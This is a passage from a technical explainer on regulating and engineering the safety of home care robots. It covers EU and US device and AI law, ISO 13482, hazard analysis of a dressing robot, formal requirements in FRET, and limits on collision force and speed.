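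Medical devices stay in Section A. If the company sells our robot as a class IIa device for monitoring illness, the robot will have to satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the AI Act's duties can be set aside because a Section A law already offers equal protection. Radio equipment is also in Section A, so if a Wi-Fi robot is exempt from machinery law as a household appliance, the AI Act applies directly to any of its AI that counts as high-risk.

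According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amendments also clarify that high-risk AI in a product does not by itself make a third-party assessment necessary if product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product against harmonised standards.

Which parts of the robot count as high-risk depends on a new definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. Under the European Union's explanatory text, systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience do not perform a safety function. Almost everything a care robot does is assistance, but this exclusion bears only on the first half of the definition. Software that steers an arm past someone's eyes may be intended purely for convenience and still qualify, because its failure could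 blind the person.

The move to Section B affects only AI that is high-risk because of its role in the machine. The rest of the AI Act still applies to conversation software in the same robot. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort a person's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A robot that pressed a lonely man to renew his subscription by saying it would miss him could come close to violating this ban, though a court would still have to find significant harm.

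### Security and liability in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements that connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also meet the Act's main duties, which include secure design and security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Medical devices are exempt because their own Regulation deals with security, so the robot's declared use also affects whether the Act applies. Data protection law governs what the robot may record and share.

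The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for damage from defects without proof of negligence. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. When judging whether a robot was defective, a court considers the needs of the group it was meant for, so it is harder for a company to argue that a healthy adult would have stepped out of the way.

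The Directive also makes it easier for an injured person to prove a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect once the person shows that one is likely. Few people could work out why a neural network moved a robot's arm to the left, for example. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, most obviously with logs from the robot.

### The same robot in the United States

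US law also begins with intended use. A machine is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent from the label, the advertising and the circumstances in which the company sells the product.

Under its general wellness policy, reissued in January 2026, the FDA does not enforce device rules against low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle. A robot that suggests a walk can fit this policy, but one that supports a person's weight as she stands is unlikely to count as low-risk, however the company advertises it.

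Under its software policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for simple prompts to follow a fixed dosing schedule. But systems that store prescribed medicines and release them on a schedule that a health professional sets remotely are in class II, the middle of three US device classes. If our robot began releasing the five o'clock tablet from a locked tray instead of just announcing it, the robot could move into class II even if its arm stayed the same.

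Aids for eating, dressing and transfer have their own class I category, which dates from when such aids were items like adapted cutlery. Manufacturers can usually sell them without prior FDA review. A product loses this exemption if its technology is fundamentally different from that of products already in the category, and a robot that decides for itself when to move a spoon may well be different enough. The manufacturer would then have to show the FDA that the robot is equivalent to a device already on sale, or ask the agency to classify it as a new type of device.

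A robot that is not a medical device is a consumer product, and no federal agency approves it before sale. The manufacturer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial hazard. UL 3300, a safety standard for robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain people, is voluntary, but a retailer or an insurer can require it. Injured people sue mainly under state law, which varies.

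| Declared use | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching objects | Machinery Regulation, or the rules for household appliances | Consumer product, with no approval before sale |
| Reminding about medicines | As for fetching if the robot repeats a set schedule; medical device if it advises on doses | No FDA enforcement for simple prompts; possibly class II if it dispenses |
| Compensating for a disability | Medical device, probably class I, plus any more specific machinery requirements | Medical device, in class I if it fits the existing category of daily living aids |
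| Detecting falls | As for fetching if it is a plain alarm; medical device, class IIa or higher, if it helps to diagnose illness | Probably a consumer product if it is a plain alarm; medical device if the company makes diagnostic claims |

A company that wants to sell one robot for all four uses has to meet the requirements for each use. It may prefer to launch with fetching and add the other uses later, in which case each addition requires a new declaration.

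### The UK, Japan and China

Great Britain's machinery regulations of 2008 derive from the older EU directive, and its medical device rules use a definition close to the EU's. Under guidance on borderline products, there should be a direct link between what an aid does and the user's disability for it to count as a medical device, so a feeding arm is more likely to qualify than a robot that tidies up. Since April 2024, consumer products that connect to a network have also had to meet basic security rules, such as a ban on universal default passwords. Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law under the Windsor Framework, so the Northern Ireland Assembly has considered the Digital Omnibus.

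Japan's national standard JIS B 8445 adopts ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots. In February 2014, Panasonic's Resyone, a bed with a section that becomes a wheelchair, was the first product certified to ISO 13482. A robot with a medical purpose instead falls under Japan's law on pharmaceuticals and medical devices.

China has also adopted ISO 13482 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 36530, and regulates medical devices in three classes. Chinese experts led the work on IEC 63310, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2025. This standard sets performance criteria, such as reliability, ease of use and noise, for robots that assist people in connected homes. A robot could meet these criteria and still have an unsafe arm, so IEC 63310 is not a substitute for ISO 13482.

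### ISO 13482 and its revision

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) covers three types of robot. A mobile servant robot moves around and handles objects, as Stretch does. A physical assistant robot supports or strengthens the user's body, and a person carrier robot transports someone. For each type, the standard describes the significant hazards and sets requirements for design, protective measures and instructions. It allows for contact between robot and person, although no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain and injury limits for collisions existed when it was published.

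ISO 13482 excludes robots that are medical devices, so which standards apply depends on the use our company declares. If we declare that the robot fetches objects, ISO 13482 is the natural standard to use. If we declare the same robot a feeding aid for people with paralysed arms, the medical standards apply instead, including one for robots that rehabilitate patients or compensate for impairments, even though the hazards to the person's face are the same.

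BSI, the British standards body, gives the reasons for the revision in *Robotics*. In 2014 the market was young and there was little experience of real use, so the standard did not account well enough for the differences between types of robot. Manufacturers also could not meet some of its requirements with the parts then on sale. The revision is meant to draw on what companies learned while certifying their products. Requirements that cannot be met do not protect users, but limiting requirements to what available parts can achieve may give frail users less protection than they need.

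ISO's 2024 draft widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in homes and businesses. It adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts, and covers wearable robots in much more detail. It drops person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people, so the safety case for a machine that carries a resident from bed to bathroom would need another basis for that function. Motorised walking frames and standing aids are not worn, so only the general clauses would cover them.

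National standards bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered a final version for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase, and the 2014 edition remained in force. The draft includes an annex that relates its clauses to the EU Machinery Regulation. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

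Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves out the hardest part. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety in a home comes from the interaction between the robot and the person and is not a fixed property of the machine. The robot changes what the person does, which changes what the robot senses and does next. For example, a man who finds the robot slow may start reaching across its arm, which then has to react to movements its designers never tested.

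According to Lee, ISO 13482 acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that come from interaction between people and robots. Lee also objects that older people, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the working groups, even though someone has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable.

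The draft partly answers this. Its clauses on autonomous decisions and on whether people notice the robot each have a part on verification and validation, and a mandatory annex covers how well safety functions must perform, so the revision does include some tests and performance requirements. Lee's narrower point holds up better, because testing whether the robot brakes in time does not show how a person's habits will change over six months beside it. ISO also has a working group on biomechanical data and ways of validating physical contact, but it covers what a body can withstand, not how people adapt.

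The complaint about enforcement is less convincing as a criticism of ISO in particular, because ISO cannot fine anyone or order a recall. Governments can, when a law refers to a standard or an authority finds a product unsafe. ISO and its national members could, however, act on the objection about representation. A committee whose members have never seen someone with Parkinson's disease freeze in a doorway may well write a clause that treats standing still as a sign that the person has finished moving.

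### What a certificate shows

ISO writes standards but does not certify products. A testing or certification body issues the certificate, which shows that it examined a particular model, for a stated use, against a particular edition of a standard. Certification to ISO 13482 is good evidence that the manufacturer looked for the hazards the standard lists and addressed them.

Two robots certified to the standard may have passed different tests. A companion report from ISO describes test methods, but the manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings from its own risk assessment, and can conclude that others are acceptable. If one manufacturer assumed that the user can step back and the other assumed that she cannot, only the second certificate is much help in judging whether a robot is safe for a woman who uses a walking frame. BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-2* describes a second companion document,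 with extra guidance for people who have little experience of risk assessment, which suggests that some of those doing this work are new to it.

Along with the certificate, an assessor should ask for the risk assessment and the test reports. These show which software version the testers used, what sort of user they assumed and which tests the manufacturer left out. None of these documents can establish that the robot suits a particular flat, such as one with a loose rug and a large dog.

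### What a software update does to it

A certificate describes the robot as it was when tested. A later software update can replace the person detector or raise the arm's speed. Evidence about the hardware, such as brake strength, may still hold after the update, but evidence about stopping distance no longer holds if the arm moves faster.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change to a machine is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it calls for certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change generally takes on the manufacturer's duties. Hospital technicians who install their own control software on a fetching robot may well be making a substantial modification. An update that the manufacturer planned does not count as one, but this is reasonable only if the original risk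 assessment covered the update, which an assessor should check.

The AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and that formed part of the original assessment. The Act also gives a grace period to high-risk systems already on the market, and the Digital Omnibus clarifies its scope. If a company lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties begin, it can go on selling identical units without meeting them. If it significantly changes the design, it has to comply in full. The rule spares companies sudden new costs for older products, but it also gives them a reason to put off a redesign that would make the robot safer.

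When the FDA approves a device, it can also approve a plan for future changes to it. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what effect it expects. Updates that stay within the plan need no new submission. Such a plan suits a learned policy that improves with data, if it sets limits that each new version must meet before it is installed in anyone's home.

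An unpatched robot with cameras and an arm is also a hazard, so manufacturers cannot solve the problem by refusing every update. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can be liable both for a defect that an update introduced and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The practical solution is to link each claim in the assurance case to the software version that supports it. When the manufacturer changes the person detector, its engineers can then see which tests to repeat, and they can keep the old version running until they have the results.

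A change to a robot's declared use can affect its legal status more than a change to its code. If the company emails its customers to say that the fetching robot now "helps manage Parkinson's disease", the robots already in people's homes may become medical devices, even though their software is the same.

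## Finding the hazards and writing them as checkable requirements

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a machine could harm someone. Engineers start it while the design can still change, and repeat the relevant parts whenever the design changes. The analysis produces a list of hazards and a measure against each one, and these measures become requirements. The dressing robot is a good example because researchers have published the work at each stage, from the first flow chart to formulas in temporal logic.

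### The dressing robot

The robot helps a seated person put on a jacket. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) analyses the hazards of a version built on Baxter, a two-armed robot. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version with a single Franka Emika Panda arm, which can carry 3 kg.

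In the later version, the person types a request to a chatbot, and a camera tracks their body position. The robot arm pulls the sleeve over the person's left hand and up to the shoulder, changing its path as the person moves. For the right arm, usually the less impaired one, the robot only holds the jacket open. If its force sensors indicate that the sleeve has caught, it pauses, then either tries to free the sleeve or asks the person for help. People also report pain through the chatbot, which takes only typed text, so someone whose left arm hurts has to type with the right hand to slow the robot down.

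Rafiq and colleagues studied how hard a sleeve normally pulls by having an occupational therapist dress seven healthy people, who held their left arms in four positions typical of muscle stiffness after a stroke. The 28 trials helped them set thresholds for telling a snag from an ordinary pull. These thresholds may be too high for someone who has had a stroke, because a healthy person imitating a stiff arm can relax it when the sleeve hurts. The team expects to adjust the thresholds for older people and stroke patients.

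### From a task to a list of hazards

Engineers first describe what the robot does and senses, what the person is expected to do, and who else may be in the room. For robot-assisted dressing, Delgado Bellamy and colleagues drew a flow chart in which the person agrees aloud, the robot finds, grips and positions the garment, and the person confirms aloud at the end. The chart assumes that the person follows this sequence. Such assumptions matter because the rest of the analysis covers only what is in the description.

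The engineers then split the task into steps small enough to examine one at a time. To find the robot's possible errors, Delgado Bellamy and colleagues used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), in which analysts apply five guide words to every step. SHARD is a variant of HAZOP, a structured brainstorming method from the 1960s. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapted the definitions of the guide words to robots. The robot in that study has two arms and holds patients in position for breast X-rays.

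The table applies the five words to the step where the dressing robot pulls the sleeve up the arm, and gives the severity ratings from the 2021 analysis.

| Guide word | Meaning for a robot | Example with the sleeve | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot does not act when it should | The arm jams or the jacket is stuck, and the person waits | Annoyance |
| Commission | The robot acts without a valid reason | A false sensor input sets the sleeve moving when the person does not expect it | High |
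| Early | The robot acts too soon | The sleeve moves before the robot has a valid path | High |
| Late | The robot acts too late | The person gives up waiting and moves, then the sleeve starts and the arm hits them | Medium |
| Value | The robot acts at the right time but gets an amount, direction or reading wrong | The sleeve moves in the wrong direction | High |

The ratings differ because each kind of error affects the person differently. A sleeve that never moves wastes their time, but a correct movement that comes late can hurt them. Not every word is useful at every step. Stefanakos and colleagues found that for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the patient's posture is valid, "early" and "late" usually amount to a wrong or missing answer.

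Applying guide words to the robot's steps is less useful for finding what the person might do, so both teams added STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the task and what feedback they get. They look for actions that would be unsafe if taken, left out, taken at the wrong time or continued for too long. Then they look for causes, such as an unclear display, and write constraints to prevent them. In the dressing task, a person may lose their balance and shift in the chair, walk between the camera and the jacket, or take the jacket out of the gripper while trying to help.

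Delgado Bellamy and colleagues counted 41 hazards from user error and 105 from robot error. The 105 comes from applying five guide words to each of 21 steps, and it includes about 25 cases where the analysts recorded only that the word did not apply. The total therefore depends more on how thoroughly they searched than on how dangerous the robot is.

Such a search is laborious. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, describes a related method that applies guide words to standard software diagrams. For a robot that helps people stand up, sit down and walk, the analysis covered 993 possible deviations in two kinds of diagram, and the project's final list had 16 hazards. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* rates this method as highly relevant to robots that work with people, but demanding because analysts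 have to draw the diagrams first.

Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards came from bad timing or from people misreading what the robot was doing, even when every component was working. Their robot originally had to respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second. After the analysis, it could carry out a command only once it had finished starting up, the patient was ready and their posture was valid. The one-second limit applied from that point. The dressing robot of 2021 had the same requirement for voice commands. If the person says "go" with an elbow still caught in the sleeve, it is safer for the robot to check first than to respond immediately.

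### Severity, likelihood and the choice of measure

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues rated severity on five levels: no hazard, annoyance (the person has to wait or becomes distracted), low (discomfort), medium (bruises and grazes) and high (a strain, a sprain or incapacity). The same event may need a higher rating for a frail person. Annoyances can also add up, and repeated false alarms may lead the person to distrust the robot. The team notes that engineers alone may not be able to judge the long-term clinical effects.

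The team rated severity but not likelihood. This is common, and Guiochet writes that likelihood is usually too complex or impossible to obtain. Without likelihoods, engineers cannot weigh frequent bruises against rare fractures. They can start with a cautious guess and correct it from records of use. A later probability model of the dressing robot does this while the robot works (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025, *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*).

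Machine-safety engineers first try to remove a hazard through design, then add safeguards, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. For a snagging sleeve, they could choose a jacket with a wide, smooth lining, then make the robot's arm stop above a set force, and finally tell the person to keep their fingers together. Many entries in the 2021 analysis rely on warnings, such as telling the user to stay still or not to pick up the garment, but someone with dementia may forget these before the robot has finished moving.

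A safeguard can also create a new hazard, such as an emergency stop that leaves someone half standing. Engineers therefore need to analyze each new safeguard the same way they analyzed the original design.

### Hazards in an older person's home

An analysis of one task leaves out much of what happens in a home. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues say theirs did not cover harm to pets, relatives or others near the robot. A home robot is also present between tasks, while parked, charging or driving past someone. Analysts therefore need to examine the rooms and the person's daily routine as well as the task, and include privacy harms in their list of hazards.

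Falls are the most obvious physical hazard. More than one in four Americans aged 65 or over fall each year. A person can trip over a robot's base, its charging cable or anything it drops. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also mention uneven floors, steps, narrow corridors, and walking frames and wheelchairs that are often moved. A robot can cause a fall without touching anyone, for example by coming up behind a person who does not hear it. A requirement against this could be that the robot stays at least a metre away from anyone walking unless that person has called it.

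Fragile skin and bone make ordinary contact more dangerous. A sleeve dragged across a forearm may tear thin skin at a force that the robot's sensors register as normal, and a light push can cause a fall that breaks a hip. The robot therefore needs limits based on the person it serves.

A parked robot can block an exit. According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, care homes have to keep evacuation routes clear, which limits where a large robot can wait, turn or charge. Nobody enforces this in a private flat, where the only free socket may be in the hallway. If a robot runs out of power in a doorway and its wheels lock, someone with a walking frame can neither push it aside nor step over it. One requirement can ban parking in marked areas, and another can specify that a person with limited strength must be able to move the robot when it has no power.

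The five guide words work well for medication prompts. The robot may skip a reminder, give one for a tablet the doctor has stopped, speak too early or too late, or name the wrong dose. In a couple's home it may also remind the wrong person. Repeated reminders are meant to prevent a missed dose, but someone with memory loss may take another tablet each time they hear one. A robot that repeats reminders must therefore be able to detect whether the person has already taken the tablet, or call someone who can find out.

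A delay in noticing an emergency may do more harm than the accident itself. Fleming and Brayne (BMJ, 2008) followed 110 people over 90 in Cambridge for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 53 were unable to get up after at least one fall, and 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more. Many had call alarms but did not use them, so a robot that detects falls automatically could help. In Guiochet's analysis, a fall with a late or missing alarm is a severe hazard, in the same category as a fall that the robot causes. False alarms matter too, because people switch off a system that keeps disturbing them unnecessarily.

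Power and network failures can turn a safe action into a dangerous one. Guiochet gives the example of a robot that starts to help someone stand when its battery is too low to finish. It stops halfway, and the person loses their balance. Guiochet recommends calculating the worst-case power use beforehand and relying on the lowest plausible estimate of the remaining charge. Guiochet also considers a robot that has enough charge but refuses to start. This confuses the patient, and the analysts gave it no severity rating. That is reasonable in a clinic, but at home the person may try to stand up alone.

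Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues want the robot to keep its core functions running locally if the network fails, and to show which services are delayed or unavailable. But a disconnected robot cannot report the failure over the network. Guiochet solves this by having the robot send a regular signal to the staff's control panel, which raises an alarm when the signal stops. In a private home, the signal would have to go to a relative or a monitoring centre.

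Unlike the other hazards, over-reliance grows as the robot becomes more reliable. After six months of correct reminders, a woman may stop looking at the clock, and her daughter may stop ringing at five. The first missed reminder then does more harm than it would have in the first week. Stefanakos and colleagues include excessive trust in automation among seven user errors that can occur at any stage. *EHAZOP* (2024) applies guide words to the ethical hazards of an assistive robot and defines each one by what the user expects. "Never", for example, means that the robot does not do something the user was counting on. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues suggest adding "periodically" to the guide words, so that analysts also ask whether too much help could make the person dependent.

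### Turning 146 requirements into 117

Engineers turn a hazard list into requirements in ordinary English, which different engineers can interpret differently. Chakraborty and colleagues rewrote all 146 requirements that other researchers had derived from the dressing robot's hazards in FRETISH, the input language of NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). These requirements cannot match the 2021 hazards one to one, because a guide word that did not apply gave no requirement, even though the 41 and 105 hazards also total 146.

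FRETISH is a restricted form of English in which every sentence has one precise meaning. The FRET tool translates each sentence into temporal logic and explains its meaning in words and diagrams (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*). Users can also simulate the formula to check whether it captures what they intended. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends the language to requirements that involve probabilities.

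The rewriting took ten weeks. An expert on the dressing robot first reviewed all 146 requirements. Two researchers then translated them, and the same expert and a FRET specialist checked every result. The researchers spent about ten hours with the dressing expert on unclear wording, or roughly four minutes per requirement. That is a small effort given that the robot touches people, but the team did not record how many points needed clarifying or how much the answers changed.

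The researchers ended up with 117 unique formal requirements. The number fell because requirements from different hazards sometimes called for the same behaviour, although some requirements also had to be split into several. One of these recommended tracking the person's position, alerting them at a boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. The team had to decide what "and/or" meant before they could express this as a formula, and they wrote three requirements. One was that the robot must pause and remind the person to stay still when a collision threatens, which was identical to a requirement from an earlier stage of dressing.

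Merging requirements can hide a difference that matters. Two of the original requirements were that the robot must listen for the person's voice while it is speaking and that it must stop speaking when the person starts. Both became the same formula, which requires the robot to stop its own audio once it has detected speech. A robot that never listens while it talks would never detect speech, so it would never break this rule. The team links each formula to the hazards behind it, which lets an assessor notice such losses.

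The total of 117 may also be slightly too high, because it is the sum of the unique requirements counted in each of six categories, and three formulas appear in more than one category.

Of the 117 requirements, 44 use the timing "immediately" and 38 use "before" (70.1% together). Another 15 must always hold, and ten have an explicit time limit. Seven only have to be met eventually. Three of these use the word "eventually", and four give no timing, which FRET treats the same way. The other three requirements use "after", "never" and "at the first timepoint". In four earlier FRET case studies, the most common timings were "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". The dressing robot's requirements differ because many concern quick reactions to a person or checks that must come before a movement.

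In an example of the second kind, the robot must dress the person correctly before it counts the task as complete. The formula rules out declaring success too soon, but a robot that never starts also satisfies it, so the 38 "before" requirements need liveness properties as well.

### One requirement from English to temporal logic

The hazard in this example is that the person walks in front of the robot and blocks its camera, so the robot no longer knows where they are. The 2021 analysis rated this hazard low and recommended that the robot stop moving. The requirement in English is "The robot shall detect loss of user tracking and immediately stop robot motion".

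To write the requirement in FRETISH, the researchers had to fill in a fixed set of fields. They left two optional fields empty: the scope, which limits a requirement to certain modes of operation, and the probability.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Upon loss_of_user_tracking |
| Component | Robot |
| Obligation | shall |
| Timing | immediately |
| Response | satisfy motion_stopped |

FRET turns this into a formula in temporal logic. With shorter names for the two conditions, it is:

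□((¬lost ∧ ○lost) → ○stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

The symbol □ means "at every step", ○ means "at the next step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Under the first part, if the robot is tracking the person now and has lost them at the next step, it must be stationary at that next step. The second part covers a robot that has already lost the person when it starts.

The formula has a gap, which a three-step example shows. At step one, the robot is moving and tracking the person. At step two, it loses them and stops. At step three, it starts moving again although it still cannot see them. The formula permits this because its first part applies only when tracking changes from working to lost, and tracking was already lost at step two.

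The cause is the word "upon", which refers to the moment a condition begins. With "whenever", the requirement would apply for as long as the condition lasts:

□(lost → stopped)

This version keeps the robot still until it finds the person again. It may be too strict, since a robot that stopped with the sleeve under tension would not be allowed to slacken it. The engineers could permit slow movement away from the body, but they would have to decide that explicitly. FRET's simulator can help find such gaps if someone thinks to try the third step.

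The formula also omits the duty to detect the loss. It starts from "lost", a value that the tracking software sets on a real robot. If the software mistakes a coat on a chair for the person, "lost" stays false and the robot can keep moving without breaking the requirement. Engineers need a separate requirement for how reliably the robot detects that it has lost someone, and they can check it only by testing.

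### What "immediately" and "high accuracy" permit

In FRET, "immediately" means in the same logical time step as the event that triggers the response, and these steps have no specified physical duration. A proof that the robot stops "immediately" therefore does not show how far the arm travels first. If the arm moves at 25 cm per second and the software takes 0.2 seconds to notice the loss and apply the brakes, the sleeve moves 5 cm before braking begins. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement does not establish a zero delay in the real robot. Each of the 44 "immediately" requirements needs a time limit in milliseconds that engineers can measure.

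Where the English was vague, the team added numbers based on the dressing expert's experience in the laboratory. "Timely" became five steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in two others. One of the 30-second limits applies whenever corrective action is needed. Half a minute may be fine if a jacket hangs crookedly, but it is a very long time if the sleeve is pulling someone's shoulder backwards. Readers can see and challenge this problem more easily when the requirement gives a number than when it says "timely".

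The threshold of 0.9 for detecting a possible collision needs the same scrutiny. FRET expresses it in a temporal logic with probabilities:

P≥1[□(possible collision → P≥0.9[detected])]

This means that whenever a collision is possible, the robot is certain to have at least a 0.9 probability of detecting it at that same step. A miss need not cause a collision, because the robot may detect the danger at the next step. If misses were independent, the probability of three in a row would be at most one in a thousand. However, they are unlikely to be independent, since a camera covered by a sleeve usually stays covered.

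Standards for machine safety functions are far stricter. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels of reliability. Even the lowest requires a function needed no more than once a year to fail less than one time in ten, so a detector that misses exactly one in ten would just fall short. Functions needed more often must meet a limit on dangerous failures per hour. Under ISO 13849-1, the safety functions of industrial robots have typically had to reach performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

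Suppose the robot dresses someone for five minutes once a day, with one possible collision each time. At a detection rate of 0.9, the robot misses about 36 possible collisions a year in 30 hours of work. That is more than one per hour, about a million times the limit for level d.

The comparison overstates the problem in one respect. The limits in these standards mainly concern faults in safety equipment, whereas a camera in perfect working order can fail to recognise an arm under a blanket. A missed collision may also do no harm if the arm is slow and yields on contact. It is therefore better to work backwards from the injuries that people are prepared to accept:

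injuries per year = possible collisions per year × chance of a miss × chance that a miss injures

If one miss in a hundred causes an injury, the robot in this example injures its user about once every three years. Reducing this to once in a hundred years would require either detecting about 99.7% of possible collisions or making the arm gentler. A threshold of 0.9 could be enough for a robot whose other safeguards make a missed collision harmless, but the engineers would then need to include evidence for those safeguards in the assurance case, because an impression from laboratory trials is not enough to justify the threshold.

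### Whether any robot could meet all the requirements

Requirements that make sense one by one can be impossible to meet together. Realisability checking looks for such conflicts before anyone builds the robot. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, a NASA paper on FRET, defines it as determining whether any implementation can always meet the requirements, whatever its surroundings do. This test is demanding because the robot can't control when someone speaks or a camera fails. FRET makes the calculation manageable by splitting the requirements into groups that do not affect one another.

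Chakraborty and colleagues ran the check on each of their six categories. In the safety category, the checking software crashed on one group of requirements, ran out of time on two and found four that no robot could satisfy. It also ran out of time on several groups concerning the robot's capabilities and the person's authority. Because of the timeouts, nobody yet knows whether the requirements in those groups are compatible. Two categories had no problems, but one of them contained only one requirement.

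Most of the failures came from missing starting conditions. The requirements do not fully define the robot's state when it switches on, so the checker has to allow for every possible state. For example, one requirement might make a robot that switches on in detection mode announce that mode immediately, while another bars announcements until the person has agreed to begin. The robot cannot satisfy both. Assuming that it always starts in standby removes the conflict, but engineers then have to make sure that the real robot does so, including after a power cut while it is helping someone dress.

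The checker also found a real conflict over confirming commands. Under one requirement, the robot must confirm a command immediately if the command is ambiguous or there is a risk. Under two others, if speech is incomplete or background noise is too loud, the robot must use a second channel, such as gestures, before it confirms. If someone mumbles a risky command over a loud television, the robot must therefore confirm it immediately but also use a second channel first.

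To fix the conflict, the team proposes requiring the robot to use more than one channel before it confirms any ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check after this change but do not report the outcome, so the conflict may remain. The new requirement also no longer makes the robot confirm risky commands, as the original did, so a robot that never confirms anything satisfies it. Separate requirements on validating commands and preventing unsafe ones may fill this gap. A safer wording would require the robot to use a second channel first and then confirm within a set number of seconds.

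FRET also cannot yet account for probabilities in this check, so it treats "with a probability above 0.9" as "always". It may therefore report a conflict that would not exist if it allowed for the permitted failures, and it cannot show whether any robot could reach the required probabilities.

The team also checked each category separately, so conflicts between categories could go unnoticed. A safety requirement makes the robot pause when there is a risk of collision, while a capability requirement makes it adapt its path when the person moves. If someone leans towards the arm, both may apply, but the robot cannot pause and follow a new path at the same time. Engineers would have to decide which requirement takes priority and then check the two together.

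## Setting limits on force, speed and falling

A requirement that the robot's arm must not hurt anyone needs a numerical limit, and engineers usually start by limiting force. But a force sensor detects a collision only once it has begun, so engineers also have to work out how fast the arm may move before contact.

### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

A moving robot arm can hit a person briefly or clamp part of their body against something such as a table. In a brief impact, which ISO calls transient contact, the body part can recoil and the force passes within half a second. Clamping force lasts longer. ISO permits about twice as much force in a brief impact as in clamping, because tissue tolerates a short load better.

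Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit by treating the robot's arm and the body part as two masses joined by a spring, which represents the person's tissue.

1. The arm approaches at speed v. When the tissue is at its most compressed, the arm and the body part are moving at the same speed.
2. Conservation of momentum gives that shared speed. The kinetic energy that has gone into the tissue by then is ½mv², where m is the reduced mass: the two masses multiplied together, divided by their sum.
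3. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/2k.
4. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed, v = F/√(mk).

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists ISO's values as 140 N for lasting contact, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. Doubling the force for a brief impact gives 280 N. With an arm of 10 kg, the reduced mass is (10 × 40)/(10 + 40) = 8 kg, and the speed limit is 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s. At that speed, the chest compresses by 11 mm and absorbs about 1.6 joules.

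The formula limits relative speed, so if a woman leans towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the arm may move at only about 0.33 m/s.

| Case | Force (N) | Stiffness (N/m) | Reduced mass (kg) | Speed limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief impact on the chest, 10 kg arm | 280 | 25,000 | 8 | 0.63 |
| The same with half the permitted force | 140 | 25,000 | 8 | 0.31 |
| Brief impact on the chest, 5 kg arm | 280 | 25,000 | 4.4 | 0.84 |
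| Chest trapped against a chair back, 10 kg arm | 140 | 25,000 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Back of the hand trapped on a table, 10 kg arm | 140 | 75,000 | 10 | 0.16 |

The last two rows follow a recommendation by Zanella and colleagues. A trapped body part cannot recoil, so they treat its mass as infinite, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot arm's mass. ISO's method lowers the permitted force for clamping but leaves the masses unchanged. The difference matters for the dressing robot because its seated user may have no room to recoil.

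The hand values come from *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). With these values, the formula predicts that a 10 kg arm moving at 0.25 m/s would press too hard on a hand lying on a table. This casts doubt on a simpler rule in the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2, which, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), treats any contact below that speed as safe.

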